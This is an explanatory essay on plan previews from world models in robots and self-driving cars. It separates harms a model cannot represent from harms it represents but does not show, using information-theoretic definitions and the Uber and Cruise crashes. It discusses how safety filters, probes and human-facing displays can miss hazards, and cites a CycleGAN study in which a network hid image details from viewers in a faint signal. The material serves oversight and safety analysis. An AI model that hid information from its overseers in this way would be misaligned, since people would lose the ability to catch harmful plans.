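# Harms a world model cannot represent and harms it represents but does not report in plan previews

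## What does a plan preview show, and where can a harm drop out of it?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop under given actions. A robot can plan by trying many action sequences in the model and then carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Researchers have built world models for robot arms, cars and game-playing programs, mostly from recordings of sensor data and the accompanying actions.

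A plan preview shows a person the predicted consequences of a plan. It may be a short video, a path drawn on a screen or a line of text. It is meant to let someone stop a bad plan in time, which requires the harm to appear in the preview. A harm can be missing for two reasons. It is unrepresented if the model's internal state contains no information about it, so that no preview could show it. It is unreported if the internal state contains the information but the step that produces the preview leaves it out. The viewer can't tell the two cases apart, because in both the preview shows a plan in which nothing goes wrong.

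### From the hotplate to the viewer

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax should get warm but must not overheat, and they set the limit at 72°C.

The true state of the world includes the temperature of the wax, the heat stored in the plate and the firmness of the grip. The robot has no direct access to any of these. It has only observations, which are the data its sensors deliver, in this case a stream of colour images. A colour camera does not measure temperature, so a pan at 60°C and a pan close to the limit can look alike until some of the wax visibly melts. An infrared camera would record the difference. Observations can also be out of date. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works,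 points out that a planner may treat an old sensor reading as current and judge its actions from the wrong starting point.

An encoder then turns the observation, often together with a short history of earlier ones, into a latent state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Later steps cannot use any information the encoder drops unless a new observation supplies it again.

A second network predicts forward. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the procedure in two lines:

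ẑ₁ = enc(o₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(ẑₜ, aₜ)

The encoder turns the first observation o₁ into the starting latent state. The predictor takes a latent state and an action a and returns the next latent state, which is fed back into the predictor with the next action. The resulting chain of states is a rollout. Errors in early steps carry over into later ones. A harm can also happen after the last step of a rollout. For example, wax keeps melting for a while after the arm has lifted the pan, so a rollout that ends with the lift may end too early.

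In LeWorldModel, the planner scores each rollout by the distance between its final latent state and the latent state of a goal picture, keeps the best action sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats. This loop doesn't require an image of the rollout. Any such image comes from a decoder outside the loop, which turns latent states into something a person can view.

The side branch can also lose information that the latent state contains. If the engineers had also trained the pan robot on infrared images, so that its latent state tracked temperature, a decoder that draws ordinary colour pictures still could not show the temperature. The display, which comes after the decoder, may show only one of many rollouts, cut it short or replace objects with icons. Finally, the viewer may be looking elsewhere. A harm that appears on the screen but is overlooked by the viewer belongs to neither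 blind spot.

The predicted latent state therefore separates the two blind spots. A harm is unrepresented if it is lost in the sensors, the encoder or the rollout, and unreported if it is lost in the decoder or the display. (A precise definition must also account for information that is present in a form no practical method can extract.) The distinction matters because a better decoder cannot reveal a harm that never reached the latent state.

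Researchers can also read the latent state without the decoder. One way is to train a probe, a small model that predicts one property from the internal states of a frozen larger model. For the pan, they would record latent states alongside temperature readings and fit a simple formula that predicts temperature from the latent state. If the formula works on recordings not used to fit it, the latent state contains information about the temperature. Another way is to train a failure classifier on labelled examples to distinguish safe latent states from unsafe ones. The classifier that Kim and colleagues use returns a number that should be negative for unsafe states.

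A latent safety filter runs such a classifier while the robot is operating. One version predicts the results of the proposed actions and takes the highest failure probability along the predicted trajectory. If that exceeds a threshold, the filter substitutes a backup motion, such as lifting the pan. None of these tools needs a picture, so they can catch a harm that the picture omits. But they use the same latent state as the planner, so they also miss any harm that is absent from that state.

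### Enough for the task, or enough for safety

The information a latent state keeps depends on its training objective. Wang and colleagues distinguish a state sufficient for the task from a state sufficient for safety. Two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. Suppose the pan robot is rewarded for holding the pan level. The same movements then earn the same reward whether the wax is at 60°C or 71°C, so the reward does not train the encoder to distinguish the two temperatures, even though the arm can stay where it is at 60°C and should lift at 71°C.

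Good prediction alone does not close this gap. Keon Woo Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a result from control theory that two situations can lead to identical forecasts of future observations and still call for different actions. The ideal would be an exact belief state, which is the full probability distribution over true states given everything observed so far. Combined with known rules for how the world changes, what the sensors deliver and what counts as reward, an exact belief state would support any safety cost defined later, but learned models only approximate it.

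Keon Woo Kim concludes that a latent state is better when it keeps what its role requires and discards what gets in the way. This is reasonable engineering advice, and several strong control systems follow it, but it protects only against hazards that someone has already specified as part of the role. Wang and colleagues add that a feature being irrelevant to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. They acknowledge that the experiments they cite on this kind of information loss measure performance in test environments and do not identify which latent features encode a physical hazard. How this loss can happen is much better established than how often it happens in real machines.

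### Why some world models have a picture to show

PlaNet plans from predicted latent states, and its successor Dreamer learns behaviour from them. Models of this type commonly learn by reconstruction, according to *Delta-JEPA* (2026). A decoder rebuilds the camera image from the latent state, and the error in the rebuilt image helps train the encoder. Developers can then produce a preview with almost no extra work by running the same decoder over a rollout. However, an error summed over pixels gives a large patch of tabletop more weight than a small obstacle on it.

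In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people judge previews of this sort in a car-racing game. The world model also has an encoder and a decoder. A user drives inside the model, guided by decoded frames, then compares pairs of decoded clips. For each pair, the user picks the better clip and indicates whether safety was the reason, for instance because the car in the other clip drove onto the grass. A reward model learns from these answers and then steers the car. If the decoder failed to draw a pothole, the user could not object to it, and the omission would also affect how the car drives.

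MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari games, produces no pictures when it plans. It predicts only the reward, the value of a position and the promising moves, which are all its search needs. TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to continuous control. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero during training to find out what its latent states contained. The decoder hardly affected play. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the average return was 359 with the decoder and 383 without it, but the decoded pictures lacked the ball.

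The missing ball could be a case of either blind spot. A program that plays Breakout well presumably has some information about where the ball is, which would mean the decoder left it out. But MuZero encodes the real screen afresh before each move, and Guei and colleagues found that its search can compensate for inaccurate latent states, so it might play well even if its predicted states lose the ball. The decoded image alone can't show which explanation is right, and a probe for the ball's position would be the natural next test. MuZero trained on rollouts of five steps, and in the Atari games the decoded images became markedly worse beyond that length.

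Joint embedding predictive architectures, or JEPA models, learn by predicting the next latent state and comparing it with the one the encoder computes from the next real image. The encoder could satisfy this objective alone by mapping every image to the same numbers, which would be useless. Developers therefore have to keep the latent states varied, and Maes and colleagues add a training term to do this. Training never reconstructs an image, which makes the model hard to inspect. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes this difficulty as a structural consequence of the design.

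Developers who want pictures from a JEPA model train a decoder afterwards. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a large video model, froze the encoder and trained a frame decoder on its outputs to minimise squared pixel error. It then applied this decoder to states from a separate predictor, although the decoder had been trained only on encoder outputs. Where predicted states differ from encoded ones, the image may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the plan. Such a decoder also returns a single image for each state, and squared error pulls that image towards the average of the possible images, so small or uncertain objects tend to blur.

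The latent state behind such a picture can contain more numbers than the picture itself. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the decoder for V-JEPA 2 features receives 1,408 numbers for each of 1,024 image patches, about 1.4 million in all, and outputs an image with fewer than 200,000 colour values. The size of a latent state is therefore a poor guide to whether it represents a hazard.

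Video diffusion models generate the picture directly. 1X (2026), which makes the household robot NEO, gives its model a starting image and a written instruction. The model generates a video of the robot doing the task, a second network computes which movements would produce that video, and the robot performs them. Here the preview is the plan, because the robot's movements are computed from the same frames a person could watch.

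According to 1X, generated videos sometimes look plausible but get depth, geometry or contact wrong, and the real hand then stops short of an object that it grasps in the video. When the company had NEO pull a tissue from a box, 30% of attempts succeeded with a single generated video and 45% with the best of eight. Visibly bad videos almost never led to success. A video is therefore better grounds for rejecting a plan than for approving one. Wang and colleagues also warn that realism may conceal physical errors in the output of generative models generally.

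Driving planners often output a path, which is a series of planned positions for the car. A path is easy to draw, but it shows only where the car will go. It leaves out what the cyclist beside the car will do, even if the system has predicted that too. Some driving models forecast more, such as which parts of the surrounding space other objects will occupy. Wang and colleagues list rare objects, hidden objects and alternative futures as likely omissions for these models.

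### What drivers and riders see in 2026

The screens in today's cars mostly show the present scene with the intended path drawn over it. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual describes a display that shows the road and detected vehicles, pedestrians, curbs and bicycles, and highlights the objects the system is prioritizing. Tesla explains on a support page of the same name that a blue line represents the driving path.

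The manual also cautions that this display may not be a "holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, because the system uses camera data that may not appear there. Missing camera data is not the same as a missing harm, but a harm the system has detected could go unreported in the same way. This matters because the driver has to supervise the car and take over when necessary. Tesla also tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue at an intersection, so it does not offer the display as a forecast.

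Waymo's riders have no such duty, and their screens have a different purpose. Waymo (2019) described a simplified view of what the sensors were picking up, with messages such as "yielding to pedestrians". Google Design described a passenger screen that shows the car's trajectory as a green path, other vehicles as simple shapes, and pedestrians and cyclists in more detail. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) announced a redesign in which some screens may show only a simplified trip status or a media player, and a "Calm Mode" shows very little trip information. The new cabin's conversational assistant, Google's Gemini, has no access to real-time driving data, so it cannot tell a rider what the car is about to do.

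Among robot makers, 1X comes closer to a real preview. It had annotators accept or reject generated videos based on physical plausibility, task completion and fit with the robot's body. They were comparing versions of the model, not approving chores in a home. The same check could happen before the robot moves, since a person can also choose by hand among the eight candidate videos. Each video covers five seconds of action and takes eleven seconds to generate.

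## How can the two blind spots be defined precisely?

In information theory, mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another, so we can use it to distinguish a harm that a preview left out from one it never had access to. Y is 1 if carrying out the plan would cause the harm and 0 if it would not. z is the predicted latent state, or the whole sequence of latent states in a rollout if the harm could happen at any step. D(z) is the preview, where D includes both the decoder and the display.

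### Mutual information

Before anyone looks at z or at the preview, there is some uncertainty about Y. Sudan and Kim (2006), in *Lecture 3*, give the usual formula for it, the entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a harm that follows from one plan in five has 0.72 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|z) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows z. Mutual information is the reduction:

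I(Y;z) = H(Y) − H(Y|z)

It is zero if the harm is equally likely whatever z is, and it equals H(Y) if z settles the matter. The two blind spots can then be defined as follows:

- Y is unrepresented if I(Y;z) is about zero.
- Y is unreported if I(Y;z) is clearly positive while I(Y;D(z)) is about zero.

"About zero" needs a scale. A harm that follows from one plan in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so even a latent state that fully determined whether the harm occurs would score close to zero. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the score by H(Y), which gives a share between 0 and 1. The result also depends on which situations the probabilities are calculated over. For example, a model trained in one kitchen may represent spills in that kitchen but not elsewhere.

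### The limit on any decoder

Suppose the decoder receives z and nothing else that bears on Y. Then the data processing inequality holds:

I(Y;D(z)) ≤ I(Y;z)

To prove it, split the information that z and the preview jointly hold about Y in two different orders:

I(Y;z) + I(Y;D(z)|z) = I(Y;D(z)) + I(Y;z|D(z))

The term I(Y;D(z)|z) is the information about the harm that the preview adds for someone who already knows z. It is zero because the decoder computes the preview from z alone. The term I(Y;z|D(z)) is the information z adds for someone who has already seen the preview, and it can't be negative. So the preview contains at most as much information about the harm as z does, and I(Y;z|D(z)) is exactly the amount that the decoder and display leave out.

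If z carries no information about the harm Y, so that I(Y;z) = 0, then I(Y;D(z)) = 0 for every decoder D, and a better decoder cannot reveal the harm. A decoder might draw smoke over some pans because its training pictures contained smoke, but the smoke would appear over safe pans as often as over overheating ones. When a harm is represented but unreported, z holds information about it that another decoder could show.

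The condition about other inputs is easy to break. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) applies the inequality to models that generate human movement from a written description. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, and each step yields an estimate of the finished movement. The estimate depends on the model's internal activations, the current noisy movement and, in one of the models, the text, so the paper counts all of these inputs on the right-hand side. Similarly, a preview decoder that also received a live infrared image could show an overheating pan that z does not encode. The viewer would then have information that the planner lacks, because the planner would still choose its actions from z.

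### A worked example with 100 rollouts

In a hypothetical set of 100 rollouts, 20 are harmful. The preview is the same for every plan, so I(Y;D(z)) is zero. We can compare two world models whose latent states fall into two groups, with no differences within a group.

| | Plans | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, smaller group | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Model A, larger group | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| Model B, smaller group | 25 | 5 | 20 |
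| Model B, larger group | 75 | 15 | 60 |

Before anyone looks at the latent states, the uncertainty is H(Y) = 0.722 bits. In model A, 72% of the smaller group is harmful, which leaves 0.855 bits of uncertainty there, and the larger group has only 0.177 bits. The weighted average is

H(Y|z) = 0.25 × 0.855 + 0.75 × 0.177 = 0.347 bits

so I(Y;z) = 0.722 − 0.347 = 0.375 bits, about half of H(Y). The harm is unreported. A latent safety filter that refuses the smaller group stops 18 of the 20 harms and costs 7 of the 80 safe plans. A decoder that drew those 25 plans with a red border would let a viewer do the same.

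In model B, both groups are 20% harmful, the same as the whole set. Knowing a plan's group doesn't change the probability that it is harmful, so I(Y;z) is zero and the harm is unrepresented. Refusing the smaller group stops 5 harms but also blocks 20 safe plans, which is no better on average than refusing 25 plans at random. Stopping every harm would require refusing every plan.

Stopping every harm would also require refusing every plan under model A, because its larger group contains two harmful plans and 73 safe ones. Positive mutual information improves the trade-off between missed harms and needless refusals, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter can catch every harmful plan.

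### States that share a latent

The example relied on a filter having to treat a whole group alike. Proposition 3 of *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the reason. Let x be the true state of the world, g(x) the sensors' observation, and E the encoder, so the latent state is Φ(x) = E(g(x)). A filter r takes a latent state and a proposed action u and returns a verdict.

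- (a) If Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u) for every action u. If u is safe from x and harmful from x′, the filter is wrong about one of them.
- (b) If g(x) = g(x′), then Φ(x) = Φ(x′).

Part (a) holds because r depends on the true state only through Φ(x), and part (b) holds because Φ is the encoder applied to the observation.

Part (a) applies to any classifier or filter that works from the latent state and the action. More training doesn't help it tell the two situations apart, because its inputs are identical in both. Part (b) helps to identify whether the information was missing from the observation or lost in the encoder. Suppose a pan at 60°C and a pan at 73°C produce the same colour image. Every encoder that reads only that image then gives them the same latent state. If the images differ but the encoder maps them to the same latent state, a different encoder could still distinguish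 the pans from the same images.

A monitor might hope to do better by watching the latent state over time. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, examine this with a system of two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, where the encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. The visible coordinate x₁ changes at the rate u + c·x₂, where u is the control input and c is a constant. The system becomes unsafe when x₂ grows large. If c is not zero, the hidden coordinate pushes the visible one, and a monitor can work it out from the motion:

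x₂ = (rate of change of x₁ − u) / c

If c is zero, x₂ does not affect x₁. Suppose x₂ is also unstable, so any positive starting value grows exponentially. With x₁ and u held at zero, a run starting at x₂ = 0 stays safe forever, while one starting slightly above zero becomes arbitrarily unsafe. Both runs produce the same history of latent states and actions, so no monitor of that history can distinguish them. This is Corollary 1 of the paper, and Proposition 3(a) extends it to a single safe-or-unsafe verdict.

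When c = 0, the latent model predicts x₁ without error, so low prediction error is no evidence that a world model represents a harm. But not every dropped variable is dangerous. If x₂ decays on its own and x₁ stays within limits, x₂ also stays within limits, and a fixed safety margin can cover it.

### Usable information

Groups of identical latent states are an idealisation, because real latent states often consist of hundreds of numbers and two recorded situations almost never produce identical ones. In a maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, moving a block changed the planner's latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and a classifier trained on those latent states could not use the difference. A consistent difference would still count toward mutual information, however small it was.

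Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar problem in cryptography. An enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To someone without the key they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of permitted prediction methods, such as all linear formulas. Each method f in the set turns z into a probability for Y, and the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any of them can reach:

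H_V(Y|z) = lowest average of −log f[z](Y), over all f in V

I_V(z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|z)

The second quantity is the usable information, and H_V(Y) is the same lowest penalty for methods that ignore z. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be much lower if V is smaller. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form may hold a lot of total information but little usable information.

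Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, makes it far more usable without adding information in the ordinary sense. A preview decoder similarly turns a list of numbers into a picture that a person can judge. Usable information still can't exceed ordinary mutual information, so the decoder can reveal a harm only if the world model represents it.

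Ghorbani shows how much the choice of readout can matter. The study used 360 short videos from the IntPhys benchmark, in which objects either behave in physically possible ways or do something impossible, such as vanish. Ghorbani encoded the videos with the encoder of the video model Wan 2.1 and tested whether the possible video in a pair could be identified from the latent states. Linear readouts were right for 50 to 55% of the pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Ghorbani then measured the size of the change from frame to frame in each cell of a four-by-four grid, ignoring its direction, and a linear readout of those sizes was right for 77.9% of the pairs. The latent states were the same in both tests, so someone who had tried only the first readouts would have wrongly concluded that the states held no information about impossible events.

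Neuroscientists and philosophers have the same difficulty with the word "represent". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses. In the weakest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter sense requires the information to be useful for the system's goals and in a usable format, and the strictest requires the system to use it. For example, signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing. Baker and colleagues stress that whether a format is usable always depends on the abilities assumed for whatever reads it.

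The middle sense is the practical one for previews, because a readout that engineers could build is enough for a warning. The planner may not use that information. A planner that scores rollouts only by how close they end to a goal image, as LeWorldModel's does, can choose a harmful route even if the model's latent states represent the harm.

Both definitions need a stated readout. Let V be the set of probes that engineers could train, and let W be the set of judgements that an attentive person could make from the preview in the time available. A harm is unrepresented relative to V if I_V(z→Y) is about zero. It is unreported if I_V(z→Y) is clearly positive but I_W(D(z)→Y) is about zero.

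Probes give stronger evidence about V when they succeed than when they fail. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a failed one shows only that this kind of probe could not extract it. Kim and colleagues make this explicit by treating their linear probe's score as a lower bound on mutual information. Firm evidence that the information is absent must come from another source, such as Proposition 3(b) when the sensors deliver identical observations.

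Subtracting the score of a probe on the preview from the score of a probe on the latent state looks like a natural way to measure what the preview leaves out, but it can mislead. The picture may make some harms easy to recognise that a simple probe misses in z, and these would cancel out harms that only z reveals. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this in their work on language models by training one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the representation under study. With the preview as the baseline, the gain from adding z estimates

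I_V(z→Y | D(z)) = H_V(Y|D(z)) − H_V(Y|D(z), z)

This is the usable-information version of the amount that the decoder and display left out. Its size depends on how flexible the probes are and how carefully researchers tune them, which has led to disputes over what information generative models contain but do not output.

### Border cases

A model can represent a harm once it has happened and still fail to predict it beforehand. Kim and colleagues had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A linear probe on the encoded colour images captured 96% of the entropy of the label for whether rice had already spilled. Yet for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of one, because the images did not show whether the bottle was full. In the definitions, Y is the future outcome and z is the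 predicted state. If the predicted states look the same for full and empty bottles, the harm is unrepresented in the forecast, even if the model recognises rice on the table well. A failure classifier that works on real images can therefore fail on rollouts.

A wrong prediction can leave a harm unrepresented. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it did in the training data. The car travelled farther in each step than the world model predicted and hit an obstacle under the earlier safety filters they tested. A harm is unrepresented if the model predicts the same harmless outcome whether or not a crash follows. The preview then accurately shows a wrong forecast, so changing the decoder would not help.

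Now suppose the model always predicts that the car will stop a metre earlier than it does. A predicted gap of less than a metre would then mean a collision, so z separates harmful plans from safe ones, and a probe trained on real outcomes could learn the offset. Baker and colleagues use a similar case, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, although their visual system receives as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. Information alone does not distinguish a correct representation from a consistently wrong one. In the car example, z represents the harm, but the preview does not report it to a viewer who takes the preview literally, because every preview shows the car stopping in time.

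A harm can also be present in the pixels of a preview without being visible. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. The reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible on the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The network that drew the maps had learned to store these details in them as a faint, fine-grained signal. Noise of about 1% of the brightness range disrupted the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression. The signal arose because training required the second network to recover the photograph from the map, and an ordinary preview decoder is not trained under such a requirement. If a preview did carry a harm in this way, I(Y;D(z)) would be high, but the harm would still be unreported because no person could use the signal.

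A harm the viewer overlooks still counts as reported if attentive people can pick out the harmful plans from the previews. Developers could test this by giving people time to study recorded previews and comparing their judgments with what happened when the robot carried out the plans.

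## Have both blind spots appeared in real crashes?

Investigators have documented two crashes that involved something like the two blind spots, one with an Uber test car in 2018 and the other with a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. Neither car planned with a learned world model of the kind described so far, so the crashes illustrate the distinction but do not test such models. Engineers had largely designed the internal representation by hand, as a list of tracked objects, each with a class, position, speed and predicted paths, although Cruise used a learned model to predict the paths. In both cases, investigators had logs of what the software computed from moment to moment. Neither car showed anyone a plan preview, so the closest equivalent is whatever information the car gave a person who could have stopped it.

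### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, described the sequence of events in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

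The software predicted where an object would go from its typical goal and its tracking history, meaning the positions the sensors had already recorded for it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, so the software could predict that they would cross only from their measured velocity, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. Objects classified as "other" also had no goal, and the software assumed that they would stay where they were.

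The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Her class kept changing, and the forecast changed with it:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
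| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's class, it had no earlier positions from which to calculate her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When it kept a class long enough to build a new history, it gave her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would move along the lane. She was walking across the lanes, and the software did not predict this until she was almost in front of the car.

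In the terms defined earlier, Y is the collision and the predicted paths stand in for z. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, this fault resembles an unrepresented harm. A preview drawn from the forecast would have shown the SUV passing something that was standing still or travelling in the next lane. The sensors had located the pedestrian when the SUV was still about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and NTSB investigators could later recover her path from the recorded data, so the information was lost between the sensors and the forecast.

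At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or to change braking very abruptly. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay action suppression and had added it for fear that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

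After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact. While the car was driving, the dashboard tablet showed only the route and the car's own movement.

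The NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, published two months after the crash, described the warning differently. According to the report, the software recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, and the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The timeline in the final report shows that the system did alert the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, after a one-second delay built into the design, so the preliminary statement is accurate only for the period of the delay.

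During that second, the car's internal state contained a predicted collision but the operator was not alerted, so this fault resembles an unreported harm. The resemblance is only partial, because Uber's engineers had deliberately withheld both the braking and the alert, rather than a decoder failing to draw the collision.

The late forecast caused far more of the delay than the late alert did. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reviewed research on driver reactions in an analysis that Cruise (2024) published after its own crash. It found that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late to prevent the collision, though it might have reduced the car's speed. A correct forecast four or five seconds ahead would have left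 time for the car or the operator to stop.

The operator could also have seen the woman without help from the software. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

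Uber changed both the car's forecasts and its response to them before resuming testing in December 2018. The updated system could predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's tracking history when the object's class changed. Uber also removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. These changes to the response addressed the unreported harm by having the car act on its own predictions, so it relied less on alerting a person in time.

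Uber then simulated the crash with newer software. The simulated car classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This suggests that the sensors had delivered enough information. But the newer software also recognised her as a pedestrian, which the old software never did, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

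A separate system might have compensated for both faults. The SUV had Volvo's own factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, started braking at 1.4 seconds and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20. Uber has since kept Volvo's system active during tests.

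### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Exponent traced the cause of this movement in an analysis that Cruise published.

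After a collision, the software chose between several responses, including an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a person and pulling over to the edge of the road for a side impact of this kind. It used its latest tracking data to determine where the impact had occurred. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, the laser sensor used for this tracking, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The tracked position was wrong, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the lane edge in the wrong place. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

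A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs while she was under the car, but it never classified or tracked her after the impact.

When the software chose its manoeuvre, Y was whether moving the car would drag a person, and z was the tracked scene and the supposed point of impact on which it based that choice. Neither indicated a person under the car, so the state used for planning did not represent the harm. A display of that state would have shown the car pulling over safely. As in Tempe, the information was lost after at least one sensor had picked it up.

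The software briefly detected the legs, so if z included the detector's raw output, a readout might have found them there and stopped the car. The published analysis does not give the detection's duration or confidence score, and Cruise redacted much of the technical detail. A detection lasting a second might have been enough for an alarm, but a single-frame detection among many false ones would have been nearly useless. "Unrepresented" still describes the planning state well, but the record doesn't rule out that a readout of the whole system would have worked.

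Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car's software had tracked the woman from more than 38 seconds before the impact and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it. The software then behaved as if she had vanished. Even without a view underneath, the car could have stayed still if it had a rule to do so whenever it lost track of a pedestrian close ahead and detected an impact.

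The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. The software registered this as a degraded state of the vehicle 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Its internal state reflected an effect of the dragging but did not identify the cause. A message based on that state could have reported a problem with the wheels, but not that a person was under the car.

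An earlier moment comes closer to an unreported harm. About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. A simple comparison of the paths could have revealed the danger, but the planner checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path. The software neither acted on the danger nor warned anyone. This applies only to the first collision, because neither predicted path showed the woman being thrown into the next lane.

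Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona received some of the evidence. According to interview notes in the law firm's report that Cruise published with Exponent's analysis, one operator saw the woman on the hood and another saw the car already pulling over. The car had begun to move before they could intervene. The car also sent the centre a three-second clip and later a 14-second one, but neither included the dragging. The cameras had recorded it, but the clips showed only what had already happened, and a longer one would have arrived too late to prevent the injury. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving.

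Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a change to the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and states that an updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. The change addresses the dragging, but the report does not explain whether the new software recognises a person under the car or stays put after more kinds of impact. Staying put would prevent this injury even if the software still could not represent the harm. The recall did not address the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, closed its investigation in *Automated Driving System* (2025), noting that the recall addressed behaviour after a collision and that Cruise had ceased operations.

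### Investigations in 2026

In a current investigation of Tesla, NHTSA makes a similar distinction between detecting a problem and telling the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which cars using Full Self-Driving met glare, airborne dust or other conditions that impair cameras. The cars have software that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA distinguishes crashes in which this software did not detect the poor visibility from crashes in which the alert came too late for the driver to react. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

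A warning about poor visibility could still help a driver when the system has no information about the vehicle ahead. But NHTSA joins the two failures with "and/or" and gives no timeline for the individual crashes, so readers can't tell from the published account which blind spot was involved in each crash. Tesla estimated that a visibility software update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

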